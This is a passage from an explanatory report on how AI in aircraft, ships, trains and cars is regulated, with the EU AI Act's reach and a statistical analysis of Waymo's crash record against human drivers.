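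The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and wants to introduce AI step by step. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* (2026) listed no draft policy on aircraft certification open for comment on 28 September 2026. The American research paper *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems. Engineers are also writing a joint industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives June 2026 as the target publication date.

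**At sea**, the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code for autonomous ships sets goals instead of prescribing equipment. An autonomous or remotely controlled cargo ship should be as safe as a conventional one and must still comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code also covers these ships when crew are on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which describes a draft. The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary version first. It expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 that would take effect on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

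Safety cases are routine on the railway. EN 50129 requires them for electronic signalling, and EN 50126 sets out how to manage safety from the first concept to decommissioning. These methods suit software in which engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code. Engineers cannot do this with a trained model, which helps to explain why the German test train described earlier has no safety function based on machine learning.

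### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI that correspond closely to the failures in this reference. Article 12 requires automatic logs. Article 14 requires human oversight, including measures to keep supervisors aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As of December 2026, none of these articles yet applies to any transport system.

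The requirements of the EU's AI Act will never apply directly to most vehicles. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment remain under their own sector laws. When the European Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements into account.

| AI system | How the duties apply | From |
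|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a car, aircraft, train or marine equipment | Through future sector rules | The Commission has had to consider them since 27 July 2026, with no deadline for new rules |
| Safety component in road traffic management | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of machinery, such as a port crane | Through machinery law | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can therefore adapt the duties to each mode, which is sensible because a shuttle can stop safely mid-journey and an aircraft can't. But "take into account" is a weak instruction, and a carmaker can't tell from the AI Act what its logs must contain. It has to look to vehicle rules, such as those on the data storage system for automated driving. Aviation is the furthest along, because EASA wrote its proposal partly in response to the Act. The July amendment extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles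 of aviation law, a change that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as a technical correction.

Road traffic management is the main exception. All three duties will apply directly to an AI system that controls traffic lights as a safety component. The Act's list of high-risk infrastructure does not include rail, air or sea traffic control.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Software that only improves convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger people. A program that saves energy by adjusting a train's speed could count or not, depending on whether separate train protection limits what it can do.

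A traffic system in service before 2 December 2027 has to comply only after a significant change to its design. If it is for a public authority, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Cities and suppliers may disagree about whether retraining counts as a significant change.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Approval is based on predictions, which can be checked against the record in service. Waymo has the largest such record for driverless cars. The company counts only miles driven without a human driver and takes the crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo's includes those in which another car hit a Waymo from behind.

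By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was about 271 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. It publishes the differences, and the approximate totals can be calculated from them.

| Type of crash | Fewer than benchmark | Reduction | Implied human total | Implied Waymo total |
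|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 357 | 82% | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% | 58 | 3 |

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) describes downloadable files with the crashes, the miles and the benchmarks. Many people never report minor injuries, so any injury rate for human drivers involves some guesswork. If an allowance for unreported crashes had raised the human total by half, removing it would leave a reduction of 73 per cent. The airbag figure is also reassuring, because it is less uncertain and shows a reduction as large as the one reported for injuries.

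The comparison group is all drivers, including those who are drunk, speeding or using a phone. If those drivers covered 5 per cent of the miles and had half the crashes, the remaining drivers' crash rate would be about 53 per cent of the average. Waymo's rate would then be 66 per cent lower than theirs, instead of the 82 per cent measured against all drivers. The UN's standard of a competent and careful driver is closer to the remaining drivers. Older cars without automatic emergency braking also raise the human rate, so part of the difference may come from Waymo's newer equipment.

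Waymo describes its benchmarks as rates for surface streets, so they are little help in judging its cars on freeways. It is also hard to judge the cars in new cities, where they have driven fewer miles. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 1.8 serious crashes at the five-city rate. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 16 per cent chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

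Three serious crashes are also few enough for chance to matter. Even if the benchmark is exact, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes, a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent.

The record is still too short to judge deaths alone. If a fleet drove 271 million miles without a death, the 3/n upper bound on its death rate would be 11 per billion miles, barely below the American average of about 12. Showing a rate 80 per cent below that average would take 1.25 billion miles without a death, or about six years at four million miles a week. Any death, including one that another driver caused, would increase the number of miles needed.

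The main finding holds despite these limits. On the city streets where Waymo has driven most, its cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, though this does not settle whether they are safe enough.

### Total harm or separate limits

One answer is to judge a fleet by the total harm it causes or prevents. Waymo estimated that its cars, driving more than four million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By the company's figures, stopping the whole fleet for four weeks would lead to about 50 more injury crashes if average drivers covered the same distance. The number would be lower if passengers took the bus or stayed at home. Even so, a regulator who grounds the fleet over a fault that has hurt nobody may cause injuries that never appear in any report.

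Koopman, a principal author of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen argue that besides having a good average safety record, an automated vehicle must avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person and must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups. A court would not excuse a driver for passing stopped school buses just because he had few crashes overall.

A hypothetical example shows how an overall figure can hide such a shift. Human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, including ten children getting on or off school buses. Driverless cars replace them and injure 180 people a year, including 20 children getting on or off school buses. Total injuries have fallen by 82 per cent, but injuries to children getting on or off school buses have doubled.

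Waymo's breakdown by type of road user is a partial answer to this objection. Over an earlier 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, so its cars do not seem to protect passengers at the expense of people outside. But these groups are broad, and crash counts leave out some kinds of harm, such as the 40-minute delay that a stationary Waymo caused to an ambulance in San Francisco.

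Repeated violations justify action before anyone is hurt, especially when a company's first repair has failed, because a software fault can repeat in thousands of cars until somebody fixes it. Defenders of the total-harm approach can reply that people break the same rules. In Austin in January 2026, four other cars passed the school bus before the Waymo did, but their drivers made separate decisions and did not share a fault.

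The two approaches conflict most when the only available response is to stop the whole fleet. In November 2026, California's regulator chose a narrower response, barring Waymo from freeways but letting its city service continue. This preserved the benefit that has good evidence behind it and kept the cars off the roads where they had repeatedly entered closed lanes. A similar limit to prevent school-bus violations might keep the cars off certain streets at the start and end of the school day. The regulator could lift it once a count of encounters with stopped buses showed that violations had become rare.
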